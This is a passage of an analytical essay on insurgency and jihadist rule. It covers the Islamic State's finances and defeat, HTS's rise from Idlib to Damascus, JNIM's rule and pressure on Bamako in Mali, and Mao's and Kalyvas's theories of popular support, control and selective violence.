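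Estimates of the balance between tax and oil differ widely. The US Treasury thought that each brought in about half of the group's income in 2015. The New York Times reports that Mara Revkin, who studied records from Syria, found that the group collected six dollars in tax for every dollar from oil. The estimates may differ partly because they define tax differently. In *Experts weigh in (part 5)*, Revkin argues that taxation without a legal basis is indistinguishable from extortion, and that the group selected religious rulings to justify what it took.

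In *The Archivist*, Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi published captured accounts from the Islamic State's treasury in Deir az-Zor, the group's richest oil province in Syria. They cover one month, from about 23 December 2014 to 22 January 2015. Oil and gas brought in $2.3 million, taxes $2.0 million, and confiscations $3.8 million, most of it at the borders. Tax revenue was therefore less than oil and gas revenue, but it was about two and a half times as much if confiscations count as tax.

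The table's first column gives the accounts in millions of dollars, and the second leaves out confiscations. The third is illustrative and reduces income by 80 per cent and fighters' pay by half. IHS Markit, a data company, estimated that the whole caliphate's income fell by 80 per cent between spring 2015 and spring 2017, and the group halved fighters' pay in 2016.

| | Actual month | Without confiscations | Income down 80%, pay halved |
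|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.4 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Fighters' pay | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Food and supplies for bases | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Police, services, aid and media | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Balance | +2.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

In the actual month, the province earned 50 per cent more than it spent, and could help pay for the war elsewhere. But the surplus depended entirely on taking people's property. The fighters and their bases took up 63 per cent of spending, and the full cost of the war was higher because the accounts don't include buying weapons or ammunition. In the last column, income doesn't cover the fighters and their bases, so no money is left to pay civilian staff such as judges and street sweepers.

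The Islamic State's revenue fell from $81 million a month in the spring of 2015 to $16 million two years later, according to IHS Markit figures reported by Oil & Gas 360. When oil revenue fell in late 2014, the group added taxes in oil-producing districts instead of looting more, according to Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation*. Later it moved money from local services to the war, according to the European Institute of Peace. People therefore paid more in taxes and got less from the government.

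Even in its best years, the caliphate could not have paid for a normal state. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that the official budget of a single Iraqi province, Salahuddin, had been $409 million. That is nearly half the maximum the whole caliphate could have earned in 2016.

### Enemies on every side

In August 2014 the group attacked the Kurds in northern Iraq and advanced towards the Kurdish capital, Erbil. Around Sinjar, its fighters murdered Yazidi men and enslaved Yazidi women and children, which United Nations investigators later judged to be genocide. American aircraft started bombing the group on 8 August, and dozens of countries joined a coalition against it that autumn.

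The group was now fighting the Kurds to the north, the Iraqi government to the east and the Syrian government to the west, as well as rival rebel groups in Syria. Iran armed Shia militias against it, and Russia bombed it from 2015, though Russian aircraft hit other rebels more often. Iraq alone spent about $9.5 billion on its armed forces in 2014, five times the group's highest estimated income.

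No government aided the group. Levallois and Cousseran see this as an advantage because a group that raised its own money did not have to please a sponsor and was harder to bankrupt. The advantage lasted only while the group was winning. Islamic State had captured hundreds of armoured vehicles but had nobody to supply spare parts, and it found replacing dead fighters much harder after Turkey tightened its border.

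Holding territory made the group easier to bomb than a small guerrilla band, because it had refineries, tanker trucks, training camps and stores of cash at known locations. Bombing alone was not enough. Aircraft could destroy an oil refinery but not the barley harvest, so Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian troops had to take the towns. Each town they took also deprived the group of taxpayers. By November 2016 the group had lost 62 per cent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 per cent in Syria, according to the coalition figures that ICSR uses.

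Davis reports in *The Islamic State in 2016* that American officials estimated 60,000 to 65,000 fighters had served in the group since 2014, of whom about 45,000 had died and 15,000 to 20,000 remained. These figures are rough at best, because the dead and the remaining fighters add up to the whole total, which leaves out anyone who deserted or went home.

The Iraqi army had lost Mosul in about four days but took nine months to retake it, from October 2016 to July 2017. The Islamic State's fighters had prepared the city for a siege, and few of them could expect mercy if they surrendered. Kurdish-led forces took Raqqa in October 2017, after a battle that destroyed much of the city. The last fighters and their families ended up in Baghuz, a Syrian village on the Euphrates, which fell on 23 March 2019.

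The group could have gone back to guerrilla warfare earlier and saved more of its men. But al-Baghdadi had called himself caliph, a title that required him to rule territory. Giving up the cities would have undermined the claim that had brought many of his followers to Syria.

### Did cruelty help or harm it?

The group filmed beheadings and burned a prisoner alive on camera. These videos made it famous and certainly appealed to some recruits. Davis cites an American estimate that up to 36,500 people from more than 100 countries had gone to Syria since 2012 to fight for various groups, and he thinks most joined the Islamic State.

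The timing of foreign recruits' arrivals suggests that victory and territory attracted more of them than the killing did. Far fewer came in 2016, when the group was losing ground but still killing as publicly as ever, though better border controls explain part of the drop. The caliphate also offered recruits benefits unrelated to the filmed violence. In 2015, a young Frenchwoman in Mosul wrote to her former teacher that she had a furnished apartment and paid nothing for rent or electricity.

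Cruelty was more useful for frightening people nearby. A sergeant who served in Mosul said the attackers hanged and burned captured soldiers, and such stories gave other units a reason to run. In August 2014 the group killed hundreds of men from the Shaitat, a tribe in Deir az-Zor that had risen against it, and no other tribe there rebelled on that scale while the group was strong.

But such fear worked only on people who could still flee or submit. In June 2014 the group murdered more than a thousand unarmed Shia recruits near Tikrit and published the pictures. After that, no Shia soldier could believe an offer to spare his life, like those the Taliban made to Afghan garrisons. Tens of thousands of Shia men volunteered to fight the Islamic State that summer, after their leading cleric called on Iraqis to defend the country. The beheadings of hostages also backfired abroad, as Abrahms noted,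 although American aircraft were already bombing the group in Iraq by then.

The Islamic State's cruelty probably both helped and harmed it, but harmed it more. Cruelty helped during a few months of rapid conquest, but afterward no enemy was willing to bargain with the group. Governments that agreed on almost nothing else were all prepared to fight it until it lost its last village.

### What remains in 2026

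The Islamic State governs no town in Syria or Iraq. After its defeat at Baghuz, it went back to extortion, threats and night-time visits in eastern Syria. *The Islamic State's Shadow Governance in Eastern Syria* found that after four years of this, it had not gained lasting administrative control anywhere there. It still has some money, including cash and gold that it buried before the defeat. New Lines Magazine's *The Buried Treasure Left Behind by the Islamic State* reports that these caches help it rebuild, though its financial network abroad is worth far more.

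The fall of Assad gave the Islamic State new opportunities and a new government to fight. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counted 16 of the group's attacks on government forces in all of 2025 and 52 in the first half of 2026 (Bigot, 2026, *ISIS attacks against Syrian forces rising sharply, warns conflict monitor*). The group then claimed no attacks in Syria from June until at least late August. *“داعش” في سوريا* (“ISIS in Syria”, 2026), published in the newspaper Al-Manar, suggests that its cells had moved from the desert into the cities and were carrying out attacks without claiming them. This is plausible but hard to check, since other armed men also shoot at Syrian policemen.

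Syria also closed al-Hol, the camp that had held many of the families from Baghuz, in February 2026. That August, UN officials told the Security Council that they did not know where thousands of people linked to the group had gone, according to Arab News' *Closure of Al-Hol camp in Syria raises concerns over thousands* (2026). ANHA's *Nine Years after Raqqa's liberation, questions remain over ISIS's return* (2026) reports that the UN has also warned that the group could exploit local tensions and gaps in government. The group's 52 attacks in six months are far from enough to take a city, but it was also weak in 2010.

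The Islamic State's affiliates now matter more than the original organisation. *ISIS remains serious threat despite years of global counterterrorism, UN warns* (Massoud, 2026) describes a group with a disrupted leadership that relies on resilient regional branches. Several branches have lost towns they once held, including Sirte in Libya in 2016 and Marawi in the Philippines in 2017. The strongest are now in Africa. In 2025 the West African branch, which grew out of Boko Haram, was still taxing farmers and fishermen around Lake Chad, and the Sahel branch dominated villages along the Mali-Niger border. In Somalia, regional forces drove another branch out of most of its mountain bases that year. The African branches control rural, thinly governed land with no city close to the size of Mosul.

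## What do Syria in 2024 and Mali in 2026 show?

HTS and JNIM both grew out of al-Qaeda and spent years governing poor areas that the state had lost. HTS then took Damascus in December 2024. JNIM cut off much of the fuel supply to Mali's capital, Bamako, in 2025 and killed the country's defence minister in April 2026, but it still held no major city at the end of 2026.

### How HTS came to rule Idlib

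HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, used the name Abu Muhammad al-Jolani during the war. He built Jabhat al-Nusra as the Islamic State's Syrian offshoot, refused to merge with the parent group in 2013, and pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda instead. Al-Nusra's suicide bombers killed civilians as well as soldiers in Damascus and Aleppo. Al-Sharaa left al-Qaeda in 2016, and the next year he merged his group with several other factions to form HTS.

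He wanted the remaining rebels in Idlib, a poor province on the Turkish border, to join him. In *The end of Jihadi Salafism?*, Drevon and Haenni (2025) report that most refused, largely because they distrusted HTS and because it was on terrorism lists. HTS fought them instead. By 2019 it had beaten its main rival, Ahrar al-Sham, and taken over other factions' courts and prisons. It let these factions keep their own troops, which were weaker than HTS's.

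HTS governed through the Salvation Government, a civilian body it helped set up in 2017. The Salvation Government began with a few ministries and gradually took over the work of local councils. According to the BBC's *Life in Idlib hints at what Syria can expect from rebel rule*, it ran the water and electricity supply, collected the rubbish and paved roads in a region of 4.5 million people. Taxes on businesses, farmers and the crossings with Turkey paid for these services and for the war.

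HTS would probably have lost Idlib without Turkey. Haenni's *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham : An ideological conversion under the microscope* says that HTS lost 30 per cent of its territory in nine months of fighting that ended in March 2020. Turkey feared another wave of refugees and had stationed thousands of soldiers in the province. In February 2020 an air strike killed more than thirty Turkish soldiers. Turkish drones and artillery then bombarded the Syrian army, and Turkey and Russia agreed on a truce. HTS made the other factions observe it. When Hurras al-Din, a group of al-Qaeda loyalists who had left HTS, broke the truce that July, HTS attacked the group and drove it underground.

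The front line hardly moved for the next four and a half years. HTS used the time to turn armed bands into an army, with a military college, a joint command for the factions and its own drones.

### Eleven days to Damascus

HTS and its allies began advancing on Aleppo on 27 November 2024. They held most of the city within three days, took Hama on 5 December and reached Homs two days later. Rebels from the south, who were not under HTS's command, entered Damascus before HTS did. Assad fled to Moscow, and on 8 December al-Sharaa spoke in the capital's Umayyad mosque.

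As few as 250 fighters carried out the first attack on Aleppo, according to Haenni. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, later said that 350 had entered the city while 30,000 defenders retreated without a fight. Putin had an interest in blaming the Syrians, but Haenni also describes an army that had stopped functioning. Orders did not reach the front, and tanks ran out of fuel because soldiers and their underpaid officers had sold it. Near Homs, militias from Assad's Alawite minority refused to keep fighting.

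HTS also gave people less reason to resist. It sent reassuring messages to Christians and Shia, and left Aleppo's Kurdish districts alone. Some Christians in Aleppo heard from Christians in Idlib that life under HTS was bearable. Haenni credits a disciplinary force of nearly 10,000 men with preventing looting and massacres in Aleppo. That number is hard to believe, since he puts HTS's total strength at 10,000 to 15,000, but he also cites dozens of witnesses from minority communities who said the fighters behaved fairly well.

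HTS won with infantry, drones and promises of safety, and did not need terrorism. Al-Nusra's early bombings had helped make it famous, but they also put it on the terrorism lists that later kept other rebels from joining it.

### Why did Assad's allies not save him?

Assad's allies had rescued him before. Russian aircraft, Iranian officers and Hezbollah infantry helped him retake Aleppo in 2016, but all three allies had less to send in 2024.

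Russia was using most of its forces in Ukraine and had few aircraft in Syria. It still bombed the advancing rebels, but bombing could not hold a road that the Syrian army had abandoned. Hezbollah had brought fighters home for its war with Israel, in which Israel killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and much of its command. Their ceasefire took effect on the day HTS attacked. Israel had also killed senior Iranian officers in Syria and repeatedly bombed Iran's supply routes there. Iran could not easily fly in reinforcements, and within about ten days of the HTS attack it was evacuating its people.

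Aleppo fell because Assad's army had decayed, and his allies were too occupied with other wars to retake it. They might have done more if the army had held out for a few weeks. But their help had always depended on having an army to strengthen, and little of it was left by the time they could have organised support.

### Did governing Idlib change HTS?

Drevon and Haenni, who interviewed HTS's leaders and others in Idlib between 2019 and 2024, argue that governing the province moderated the group. HTS had too few members to run Idlib's 1,200 mosques, so it left the local clergy in place. The clergy followed Sufi customs that strict jihadists abhor, such as visiting saints' tombs. HTS dropped its dress codes for women and its ban on music in schools, and returned some confiscated houses to Christians. Hardliners who objected lost their posts or went to prison.

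In this account, HTS moderated because it wanted control. It needed Turkey's protection and the population's cooperation, and the jihadist old guard threatened both. Drevon and Haenni nevertheless consider the change real. Before Assad fell, they argued that HTS could not go back to its old ways because it had expelled the radicals and then had to stay moderate to survive.

The political scientist Sascha Ruppert-Karakas disagrees. In a review of Haenni and Drevon's *Transformed by the People*, Ruppert-Karakas objects that HTS's leaders controlled the authors' access and that the book leaves out most of the exiled opposition, who could speak more freely. Ruppert-Karakas also argues that HTS had shaped the society that supposedly changed it. HTS tolerated religious conservatives but intimidated or eliminated liberals and leftists, so on this view the "silent majority" to which it adapted was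 silent partly because of HTS. Ruppert-Karakas holds HTS responsible for the murder of Raed Fares, a radio journalist and activist shot dead in 2018.

Both accounts say that HTS changed in order to keep power, so they agree on more than they suggest. The change was more than a show for foreigners. A Christian friar near Idlib told the BBC that life had been very hard until HTS began to change about two years before Assad fell. But his village had only 250 people left, and with HTS in charge, he said, they had no choice but to trust the group.

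Violence after HTS's victory undermined the claim that the group could not go back. In March 2025, after Assad loyalists ambushed security forces on the coast, government troops and allied gunmen killed hundreds of Alawite civilians. In July government forces took part in killings of Druze, another religious minority, in the southern province of Suwayda. Haenni and Drevon blame commanders who exceeded their orders and radicalisation among the lower ranks. Ruppert-Karakas thinks leaders may spread responsibility for violence so that they can deny it. Either way, the moderation of al-Sharaa's circle did not protect these civilians from men fighting on his side.

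### Syria under al-Sharaa

Al-Sharaa became interim president in January 2025 and has since had more success abroad than at home. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* notes that in November 2025 he became the first Syrian leader to visit the White House, and that he made an official visit to Berlin in March 2026. The United States has taken HTS off its list of terrorist organisations and lifted most of its sanctions on Syria.

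In January 2026 government forces also took much of the north-east from Kurdish-led forces. Al-Sharaa was still president that summer. The Islamic State attacked his troops more often than in 2025, but its attacks did not threaten Damascus.

Al-Sharaa's government has a weak claim to represent Syrians. Electoral committees and the president, not ordinary voters, chose the members of the first parliament. The government also had to expand quickly, because the Salvation Government had fewer than 7,000 civil servants when HTS took over the whole country. HTS has won outright, but it is too soon to say whether it has built a state that would survive the loss of al-Sharaa.

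### JNIM's rule in the villages

JNIM's predecessors have governed northern Mali before. In 2012 they seized it in alliance with separatists from the Tuareg, a people of the Sahara. The jihadists then flogged and executed people in public and destroyed centuries-old tombs in Timbuktu. French troops drove them out of the cities in 2013, and four of the surviving groups formed JNIM in 2017. Garofalo (2026), in *JNIM*, calls the group a federated coalition in which the northern leader, Iyad Ag Ghali, bargains with local notables, while Amadou Koufa, in central Mali, relies more on the grievances of the Fulani, many of whom are herders.

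Malian army officers took power in coups in 2020 and 2021. They expelled about 15,000 French and UN soldiers and brought in Russian mercenaries. JNIM spread as the foreign troops left.

In Poutchi, a village by the Niger River, JNIM members summon the male villagers to the mosque every few months to collect a tax on crops and cattle. They later give food, medicine and animals to the poor. In *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and Crowe, 2026), seven residents of central Mali say the group also settles land disputes between herders and farmers and lets aid workers come and go.

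Elsewhere JNIM makes agreements with villages that have given up resisting it. A Radio France Internationale report, republished in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), describes how this worked around the town of Bankass. JNIM stopped buses and took hostage the passengers from villages that had refused an agreement. Its men killed some villagers who tried to reach their fields. By June 2026 local leaders had given in, and people began returning to 14 villages, some after almost seven years away. They can now farm and travel, but they have to close the state schools, veil the women and pray as JNIM prescribes.

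Hundreds of Malian villages live under such agreements. The government publicly refuses to negotiate with JNIM, but it tolerates these agreements and sometimes quietly encourages them.

### The pressure on Bamako

JNIM announced a blockade of fuel imports in September 2025. Mali brings in about 95 per cent of its fuel by road, mostly from ports in Senegal and Ivory Coast, and JNIM could make the roads dangerous without holding them. Bellingcat documented at least 130 destroyed tankers in the first few months, according to allAfrica. Drivers in Bamako queued for hours, schools closed, and some districts lost power for about fifteen hours a day.

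The army responded by escorting convoys, which brought in 200 to 300 tankers a week from November. On 25 April 2026, JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist movement, attacked Bamako and several other cities at once. At Kati, the garrison town outside the capital where the ruling officers are based, a suicide truck bomb killed Defence Minister General Sadio Camara, his wife and at least two of his grandchildren, according to *Victory for al-Qaeda’s Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe* (Nasrullah, 2026). The two groups also took the northern city of Kidal. The government arrested civilians and serving soldiers on suspicion of helping the attackers.

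On 28 April JNIM declared a "total siege" of Bamako. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) documents that its fighters burned more than 40 civilian vehicles bound for the capital in two weeks of May. But the siege was never total, and more than 900 tankers arrived under escort on 30 August. People in Bamako told Radio France Internationale that the queues had gone and the power stayed on for most of the day. In Mopti, in central Mali, people still had only five hours of electricity.

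The convoys depend on Turkish-made drones and on Africa Corps, the Russian state force that replaced the Wagner Group mercenaries. By one estimate, Africa Corps has about a thousand people, too few to reopen the roads to ordinary traffic. JNIM, however, has not been strong enough to close them completely.

### Who holds what at the end of 2026?

The government holds Bamako and all the other large cities. Its troops and Africa Corps retook Kidal in early October after months of bombing, when the FLA and JNIM withdrew without a fight. allAfrica reported a month later that the city was almost empty and that the governor had not moved back. The army also holds the nearby towns of Anéfis and Aguelhoc, but had not tried to retake the area along the Algerian border, where many of the rebels had gone.

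JNIM dominates much of the countryside in the centre and carries out attacks almost daily in the centre and south. In September it attacked a post on the edge of Bamako and a drone base at Sévaré. At the end of November it began blockading Tonka, a town near Timbuktu, after Malian and Russian troops had set up a position at its entrance. Mines blew up several vehicles outside the town, and traders stayed away from the Sunday market. On 30 November JNIM claimed to have briefly taken an army post near Djenné, according to allAfrica.

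The fuel blockade of Bamako is harder to assess. Vigil Consilium's *Does corridor pressure tighten or ease?* (2026), from a small monitoring site, found no reports of attacks on tankers in Mali between 10 October and 1 November. It also found no reports of escorted convoys reaching the capital, so the lack of reported attacks may only mean that news was scarce.

### Has JNIM become less brutal?

Corey-Boulet and colleagues found some evidence that it has. A herder in Poutchi said that five years ago JNIM's men threatened to cut the throat of anyone who questioned their version of Islam, but no longer talk like that. After the April attacks, JNIM filmed itself preparing to release captured soldiers, whereas jihadists in Mali had executed prisoners after earlier victories.

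Corinne Dufka, who has studied Mali's jihadists for more than a decade, told Corey-Boulet and colleagues, "The stronger they have become, the less brutal they have to be." If she is right, their restraint depends on people obeying them. The seven residents all lived where JNIM was already in charge, and they feared reprisals if it identified them.

JNIM treats people who resist it much more harshly. In July 2026 its fighters routed the army at Kouakourou, in central Mali, and ordered all 5,000 inhabitants to leave, allAfrica reported. In late November gunmen shot an imam in his field near Banamba, north of Bamako, because he had refused to pay JNIM's tax, according to local sources. Mali had 2,444 closed schools in October, up from 1,300 in 2020, although JNIM did not close all of them.

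The army's killing of civilians makes JNIM's rule look better. Human Rights Watch found that Malian soldiers killed 38 civilians, 23 of them children, in operations against Fulani communities over four days in May. A herder who fears both sides may prefer JNIM because it leaves him alone once he has paid.

### Could JNIM do what HTS did?

The two groups compare as follows on the five supporting conditions.

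| Condition | HTS in 2024 | JNIM in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular support | Grudging in Idlib, with wide hatred of Assad elsewhere | Some among Fulani and Tuareg, mostly submission elsewhere |
| Territory | Most of one province, behind a frozen front line | Much of the countryside, no major city |
| Administration | Ministries, police and a small civil service | Village courts, taxes and local agreements |
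| Outside sponsors | Protection by Turkish troops | No known state sponsor |
| Weak opponent | A hollow army whose allies were busy elsewhere | An overstretched army with Russian and Turkish-made support |

Assad also seemed safe until two weeks before he fell, which is a reason to take JNIM's chances seriously. The April attacks reached the homes of Mali's rulers, and Nasrullah reported in July that many observers thought JNIM's victory was only a matter of time. JNIM also seems to be copying some of HTS's politics. It has issued a statement in French calling on all Malians to help overthrow the government, and it makes videos in Bambara, the main language of the south. The FLA's leader says he is urging JNIM to leave al-Qaeda and that it is responding well.

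Nasrullah himself thinks that a JNIM government would be far more dangerous than HTS's. He argues that JNIM wants to abolish the region's borders and that its fighters are too radical to settle for an Islamic state in Mali alone. HTS once had many such fighters, but it removed them over several years while Turkish troops protected its front line. JNIM has no such protection, and its leaders might split the coalition if they tried to do the same. JNIM has also not left al-Qaeda. Haenni and Drevon warn against treating HTS as a model for other groups.

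Bamako would also be harder for JNIM to govern than Idlib was for HTS. JNIM's judges and tax collectors have worked in villages, where they can manage without power stations, banks and hospitals. HTS had run a provincial capital for years and still had too few officials to govern Damascus. JNIM has not eliminated its rivals. The Islamic State's Sahel branch killed about fifty civilians in the eastern region of Ménaka in October, and the FLA has its own army and aims.

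The rebels lost Kidal but kept their fighters, so the loss is weaker evidence against JNIM's prospects than it seems. It still shows that Mali's army and its Russian allies can recover a city, which Assad's army could not do in 2024. The government has also sought help from Morocco and Algeria, so it may not depend on Russia alone for long.

JNIM is therefore unlikely to repeat HTS's march on the capital soon, and it may not intend to. Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the group wants a part in talks about Mali's future. Mali's present rulers refuse to negotiate. But they came to power through coups, and another group of officers could remove them and make a deal. JNIM might then gain ministries, or recognised control of its villages, without taking Bamako.

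## How do popular support, territory and administration feed one another?

People in central Mali pay taxes to JNIM and take their disputes to its judges, perhaps because they like the group or because it is the only armed force nearby. If rebels need popular support to gain territory, they have to persuade people before they can rule them. But if controlling territory is enough to make people obey, a well-armed minority can start ruling without much support.

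### Mao's order of events

Mao Zedong, who led China's Communists to power in 1949, made the best-known case that popular support comes first. Writing during the war against Japan, he compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they live in. On this view, fighters who paid for their food and returned what they borrowed would find villagers willing to hide them and report on the enemy.

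In lectures in 1938, Mao divided the war against Japan into three stages. First, the stronger Japanese would advance while the Chinese gave up ground to save their forces. A long stalemate would follow, in which guerrillas wore down the Japanese and ran base areas behind Japanese lines. Finally, the Chinese would counter-attack with regular armies. Later rebels, and the officers who fought them, turned this into a general model in which rebels organise the villages, fight as guerrillas, then build an army and take the cities.

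Mao thought a base area needed armed forces as well as popular support. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) quotes him as saying that the presence of armed forces was the first condition, and that without them "nothing can be done". In internal documents, his party complained that willing heroes became scarce as the danger rose. In 1941 a senior political officer reported that resistance work stopped in areas the Communist troops had left, and that local party branches had turned openly hostile to the army's leaders.

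### Control before cooperation

Kalyvas argues, against the usual view, that the more fully an armed group controls a place, the more the people there will cooperate with it, whatever they thought before the war. His argument depends on separating what people feel from what they do, because war makes it dangerous for them to act on their real views. A farmer in Hiep Hoa, in South Vietnam, might attend a Communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Communists could then report that 90 per cent of villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported a turnout of more than 95 per cent and near-unanimous support for anti-Communist candidates.

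Even joining an armed force is weak evidence of belief. The Milice was a militia that fought the Resistance for France's pro-German wartime government. One study of court records from the period found that about 5 per cent of its men had joined out of conviction, while between a quarter and a third wanted to avoid forced labour in Germany. Young men who wanted to avoid forced labour were more likely to join the Resistance if they lived in the countryside.

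The governments of Mozambique and Tanzania both moved peasants into new villages, which the peasants hated. In Mozambique, thousands joined the RENAMO rebels, who let them destroy the villages, but only after RENAMO had driven the army out of their area. In Tanzania, where no armed group challenged the state, the same anger did not lead to an insurgency.

During the Greek civil war, villagers' cooperation changed with control of their area. In 1947 British officials reported that people in a mostly anti-Communist part of the Peloponnese were ready to give in to the Communist guerrillas because the government could not protect them. In early 1949 the army returned in force. The villagers were surly for a few days, but began giving the soldiers information once they realised that the army meant to stay.

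Most of this evidence is anecdotes from dozens of wars, many told by officers with a side to defend. Kalyvas's account also leaves room for popular support. He assumes that every war has a small, committed minority, and an armed group needs such people before it can control anything. In one district of northern Mozambique, a chief whom the government had alienated welcomed RENAMO before the group could protect him. In Vietnam's Long An province, many peasants favoured the Communists but avoided helping them openly until government officials had gone. Mao's account explains why these peasants were willing to help, but they acted when Kalyvas's account would predict.

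### The price of informing

Rebels can survive only if their neighbours keep quiet. In the invented case of the League, a shopkeeper on the valley road knows where the rebels' tax collector sleeps. The police offer her a reward for telling them, but the League will take revenge if it finds out.

She gains by informing only if the reward is larger than the chance of revenge multiplied by its cost:

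reward > chance of revenge × cost of revenge

Suppose a potential informer values the reward at 1 and the harm from revenge at 20. If the chance of revenge is 2 per cent, the expected harm is 0.4, so she gains by informing. At 5 per cent, the expected harm is 1, which cancels the reward. At 10 per cent, it is 2, so she would lose by informing. The League can therefore silence her with only about a 5 per cent chance of catching her, whether or not she supports the League.

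The police can persuade a villager to inform on the League without changing her opinion of it. They can raise the reward, or reduce the risk of revenge by keeping her name secret or stationing men in the village. Secrecy is hard to keep in a small place. In one Greek village, so many people recognised the hooded informer who came with the German troops that he had to take the hood off. Police who visit only by day offer little protection.

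Real people judge risk less exactly, and Kalyvas notes that they may treat a very small risk as none. When he asked Greeks why anyone had informed despite possible revenge, they pointed to their neighbours' dangerous driving. The shopkeeper may therefore ignore a 1 per cent danger but panic at a 10 per cent one after seeing what happened to somebody she knew.

### Five zones and a test in Greece

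Kalyvas uses this reasoning to predict where armed groups kill selected individuals. He divides a country at war into five zones, from full government control to full rebel control. Rebels can kill an informer only where somebody is informing and somebody else dares to name that person to them. The table shows his predictions for rebel killings.

| Control | People helping the government | People willing to name them to the rebels | Selective killing by rebels |
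|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | Nearly everyone | Hardly anyone | Little or none |
| Mostly government | Many | Few | Little |
| Evenly divided | Some | Few, since both sides can take revenge | Little or none |
| Mostly rebels | Some, in secret | Many | Most |
| Rebels only | Hardly anyone | Many | Little, for lack of targets |

The government's selective killings mirror this pattern, with most occurring where the government is dominant but not secure. A review from Air University Press points out the surprising prediction that evenly divided villages, the nearest thing to a front line in this kind of war, should be fairly peaceful for civilians.

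Kalyvas tested the model in the Argolid, a farming region of southern Greece where Communist-led partisans fought the Germans and their Greek allies in 1943 and 1944. In his chapter *Empirics II*, he reconstructs the war in every village from interviews, court archives and other histories. Selective killings did cluster where one side was dominant but not secure, and they were rare in evenly divided villages. One man told Kalyvas he never reported the leftists who had caused his uncle's death because partisans were still moving around the village.

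The model also made wrong predictions for some villages. It leaves out motives such as family feuds, and the interviews took place decades after the events. The Argolid is one small region, so the study gives stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than that it decides the outcome of whole wars.

### Why random killing wastes fear

The shopkeeper keeps quiet because silence is safer than informing. Suppose informing carries an 8 per cent chance of death and silence carries none. The expected loss from informing is 1.6, which is more than the reward. Now suppose the League stops looking for informers and shoots villagers at random, so everyone has a 4 per cent chance of dying, whether or not they inform. Informing then adds no danger, so she may as well take the reward. If the police also offer informers a safe room in town, informing becomes the safer choice.

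If the League shoots informers and also kills people at random, its threat can still work, because informing remains more dangerous than staying silent. A bomb in the capital also barely changes the risk for a shopkeeper in the valley, so a group can kill crowds in one place and punish selectively in another, as the Taliban did.

According to Kalyvas, selective violence doesn't need to be very accurate to work, as long as people believe that the killers are choosing their victims. An Algerian recalled that when the FLN killed someone nobody had suspected, people concluded that the victim must have been a traitor. Armed groups need a network of local informants to create this belief, and obvious mistakes destroy it. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armed groups kill indiscriminately, even where it backfires, mainly because it takes much less effort than finding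 out who did what.

Governments face the same problem. RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) identifies 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment, and 23 of them lost. By the study's totals, eight of the other 26 governments lost. But governments may turn to repression because they are already losing.

There is also good evidence that random violence can reduce rebel attacks. The political scientist Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages that it had not shelled. Rebel attacks from the shelled villages fell by about a quarter relative to the others. Random violence may drive people to the rebels only where the rebels can protect them. It may also turn villagers against rebels whose presence attracts the shelling.

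### Liking a group and supplying it

A villager who dislikes the League but gives it rice is more useful to it than an admirer who gives it nothing. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2010) tried to measure this difference in *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers*, a RAND study of 30 insurgencies that began and ended between 1978 and 2008. They looked at five things an armed group has to keep obtaining: recruits, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary.

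Governments won eight of the 30 wars, and in all eight they had disrupted at least three of the five kinds of rebel supply. None of the 22 losing governments had disrupted more than two. Popularity and supply usually went together, but in the five wars where they did not, the outcome followed supply. The governments of Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan lost despite having majority support in the area of conflict, because they could not cut off the rebels' supplies. Turkey and Croatia cut off the rebels' supplies and won without majority support there.

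RAND then extended the study to 71 insurgencies between 1944 and 2010. It left 12, including the FLN's war, out of the main comparison, nearly all because it judged that the end of colonial rule or apartheid had decided them. The published totals for the other 59 imply the following results, assuming that a majority backed one side or the other in each war.

| | Government cut supplies | Government did not |
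|---|---|---|
| Majority favoured the government | Won 16 of 16 | Won 0 of 3 |
| Majority favoured the rebels | Won 12 of 14 | Won 0 of 26 |

In this table, governments with majority support still won more often (16 of 19 wars) than those without it (12 of 40). But popularity made little difference among governments that cut supplies and none among those that did not.

The almost perfect score is suspect because the researchers judged supplies in the decisive phase of each war, when a group close to defeat would be short of recruits and money for any number of reasons. The supply measure may therefore partly reflect that the government was already winning. Individual analysts also decided which side had the better of a mixed outcome, as RAND explains in its volume of case studies. The 17 wars in which popular support and supply favored different sides are more informative. The outcome matched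 supply in 15 of them, but only three of the 17 involved a government with majority support that failed to cut supplies.

Popularity may also help a government cut an armed group's supplies. Christopher Paul writes in *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* that governments have usually cut supplies by combining local persuasion with border control or diplomacy. When a group gets its rice and recruits from nearby villages, the government has to change what the villagers do, and treating them better is one way to do that.

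The source of a group's money may also affect whom it attacks. In *Don't Bite the Hand That Feeds* (2018), Fortna, Lotito and Rubin argue that rebels who live on local contributions have a strong reason to avoid terrorism, because it disgusts the people who pay. A group that sells diamonds or drugs depends less on local goodwill. In their data, groups that lived off natural resources used more terrorism, which fits the argument. But a group may also turn to drugs because its violence has already driven away local supporters.

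The argument is weaker where donors and victims belong to different communities. A group can bomb another community's buses without losing many of its own donors, and some may approve of the attacks.

### What land adds and what it costs

Holding territory lets rebels do things that are nearly impossible in hiding. They can train two hundred people at once instead of three in a flat, repair trucks, treat the wounded and tax a harvest. Larger units can then attack a barracks, which yields far more weapons than stealing from individual policemen.

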